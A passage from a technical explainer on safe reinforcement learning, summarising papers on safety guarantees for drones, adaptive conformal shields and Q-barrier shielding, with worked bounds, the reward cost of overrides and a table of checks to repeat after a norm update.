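Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, consider systems in which one part drives another but not the reverse. In a quadrotor drone, for example, the tilt affects the position, but the position does not affect the tilt. They train the policy in a simplified simulator, where it can set the tilt directly. On the full drone, the policy requests a tilt and a separate controller tries to produce it. They prove that the drone stays in its safe area for the whole run of T steps with probability at least

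1 − δ − L (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure in the simplified simulator, and e₀ is the initial gap between requested and actual tilt. A fraction α of the gap remains after each step, and β measures how much a new request adds to it. D bounds the total expected change in the requests over the run, and L measures how strongly the tilt affects the drone's next position and velocity.

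Suppose δ is 0.025, L is 0.01, e₀ is 0 and βD is 1. If half the gap remains after each step, the guaranteed probability is 1 − 0.025 − 0.02, or 95.5 per cent. If nine tenths remain, the probability falls to 87.5 per cent. A norm update can invalidate the guarantee in two ways. It can add a forbidden area, which changes what counts as safe, so the old δ no longer applies. It can also add a filter that overrides the policy, which can increase D by making the requests change more abruptly.

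Rabiei and colleagues tested a simulated drone from 100 starting conditions with each controller setting. The drone left the safe area only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. This supports the link between tracking and safety, but it does not test the size of the bound. The researchers say the effect of changing requests was hard to isolate. Zero failures in 100 random starts would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

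*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in quantities that the agent cannot observe, such as friction or mass. Its shield estimates the current dynamics from recent moves, predicts the result of each candidate action and subtracts an error margin. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts this margin to recent prediction errors so that errors exceed it only at a chosen rate δ. For example, if the shield predicts that an action will leave a robot 50 centimetres from a kerb and the margin is 20 centimetres, the action passes the check. If the robot reaches a slippery road and the margin grows to 60 centimetres, the same action fails.

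Their theorem assumes that the prediction error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. The long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

δ + ε̄ (1 − δ)

where ε̄ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0, at most 2 per cent of steps are unsafe, which could still mean 20 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Rabiei and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe step at all. If ε̄ is 0.05, the bound rises to 6.9 per cent, and if ε̄ is 1, it allows every step to be unsafe. A new prohibition can raise ε̄ by leaving fewer safe actions, even if the predictions remain equally accurate.

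In tests with two simulated robots and four tasks, Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, friction and other quantities beyond the range used in training, and added obstacles. Combining the shield with a safety term in training gave a better balance of reward and safety than the other methods, but increased running time by 5 to 45 per cent across the tasks. They warn of "false confidence" if users trust the guarantee where its assumptions fail. For example, if a road suddenly freezes, prediction errors can exceed the shield's margin until the shield adjusts it.

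In the third study, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) keep the trained networks fixed and give them a growing record of recent experience as input. For each action, a shield predicts the future cost and subtracts it from the remaining cost budget to get the action's safety margin. They prove that the best margin available at the next step is at least the current action's margin minus the errors in estimating the cost and predicting the next state.

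Suppose the margin is 3 and the two errors together are at most 0.8 per step. If the agent always takes the action with the largest margin, the margin is at least 0.6 after three steps. After four steps the lower bound is −0.2, which no longer guarantees that the budget is sufficient. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues therefore treat the margin as a risk signal, not a certificate. By default, their shield only makes risky actions less likely.

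After a short period of experience, the shield earned more reward than the strongest comparison method on four of five benchmarks, and its average cost was equal or lower on all five. An engineer can also change the budget without retraining. In the tests, the agent kept to most budgets. Violations occurred mainly when the budget was close to zero, so the method is less reliable for outright bans.

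### The cost in task reward

An update also affects how much task reward the agent earns. If a checker, planner or shield overrides some of the trained policy's actions, the performance difference lemma gives the exact change in expected reward. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), Kakade and Langford (2002) were among the first to state it.

Let π be the trained policy and π′ the policy that results from the overrides. V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under π. The advantage of an action is the gain or loss from taking it once and then following π:

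A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The lemma states that

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A^π(s, a) ]

E averages over the states that the new policy π′ visits and the actions it takes there. A visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the weights add up to 1.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) includes a short proof. The expected advantage at step t is the expected value of rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over all steps cancels every V^π term except the first, which leaves the new policy's total reward minus V^π(s₀).

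If π always takes the action with the highest Q-value, steps without an override have an advantage of 0, so only the overrides contribute. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, overrides occur in 5 per cent of the new policy's discounted state visits, and each costs 2 on average. The total loss is then

1/(1 − 0.9) × 0.05 × 2 = 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1

The formula holds on the robot's first map. The ban causes one override, at the depot, where the street is worth 8.1 and the park 9, so the override loses 0.9. The first step has a weight of 0.1, so the formula gives a total loss of 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which equals the difference between the routes.

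The 5 per cent must be measured on the new policy's visits, but before the update the engineer has logs only of the old policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) cites a bound on how far the two policies' visits can differ. If overrides would affect 5 per cent of the old policy's discounted visits, the bound for γ = 0.9 allows up to 45 per cent of the visits to shift to other states. In the worst case, overrides would affect half of the new policy's visits, and at 2 per override the loss would be 10 instead of 1.

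Such a shift can happen because the policy never learned to continue after an override. Suppose the street runs alongside the park and has a gate at every corner. A robot trained to use the park tries to enter at the first gate. The shield blocks it and sends it on, but the robot tries again at the next gate, so one ban leads to an override at every corner. A policy trained with the ban would choose a route for the whole journey and might avoid this street altogether.

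The estimated loss from each override may also be wrong. The lemma uses the true values of π, but the engineer has only the learned Q-values. These are least reliable in rarely visited states, and overrides tend to lead the agent there. If the table shows a loss of 2 but the robot then gets stuck in an unfamiliar side street, the true loss is larger. The engineer should therefore measure the reward in a simulator with the overrides switched on.

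If the true loss from any single override is at most c, the total loss is at most c/(1 − γ), whatever states the agent visits. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 20. A filter could enforce such a limit by refusing any override that would lose more than c, but it would then have to allow some violations.

### What to verify again

The checks depend on what has changed. An engineer should start with the labels, because every later check relies on them. If the city withdraws a permission, the checks for a new prohibition apply.

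| Change | What the engineer must verify again |
|---|---|
| New prohibition or obligation | Whether the labelling function detects everything the norm mentions; whether the agent can keep the new norm together with the old ones; whether each agent is in the new winning region or can reach it within the grace period; how much reward the overrides cost |
| New norm about a sequence | All of the above, plus the monitor's start state and the log used to choose it |
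| Removed norm | Which open duties survive; whether another rule still implies the norm; whether the remaining norm weights are still large enough |
| New order of priority | Which norm prevails in each conflict; whether the norm weights produce that order |
| Tighter numerical limit | How much of the allowance each agent has already used; the measured cost under the new limit |
| New sensor or labelling function | Missed detections and false alarms for each label; every norm and monitor that uses those labels |
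| Changed environment | The model, the error margins and every guarantee that depends on them, even if the norms are the same |
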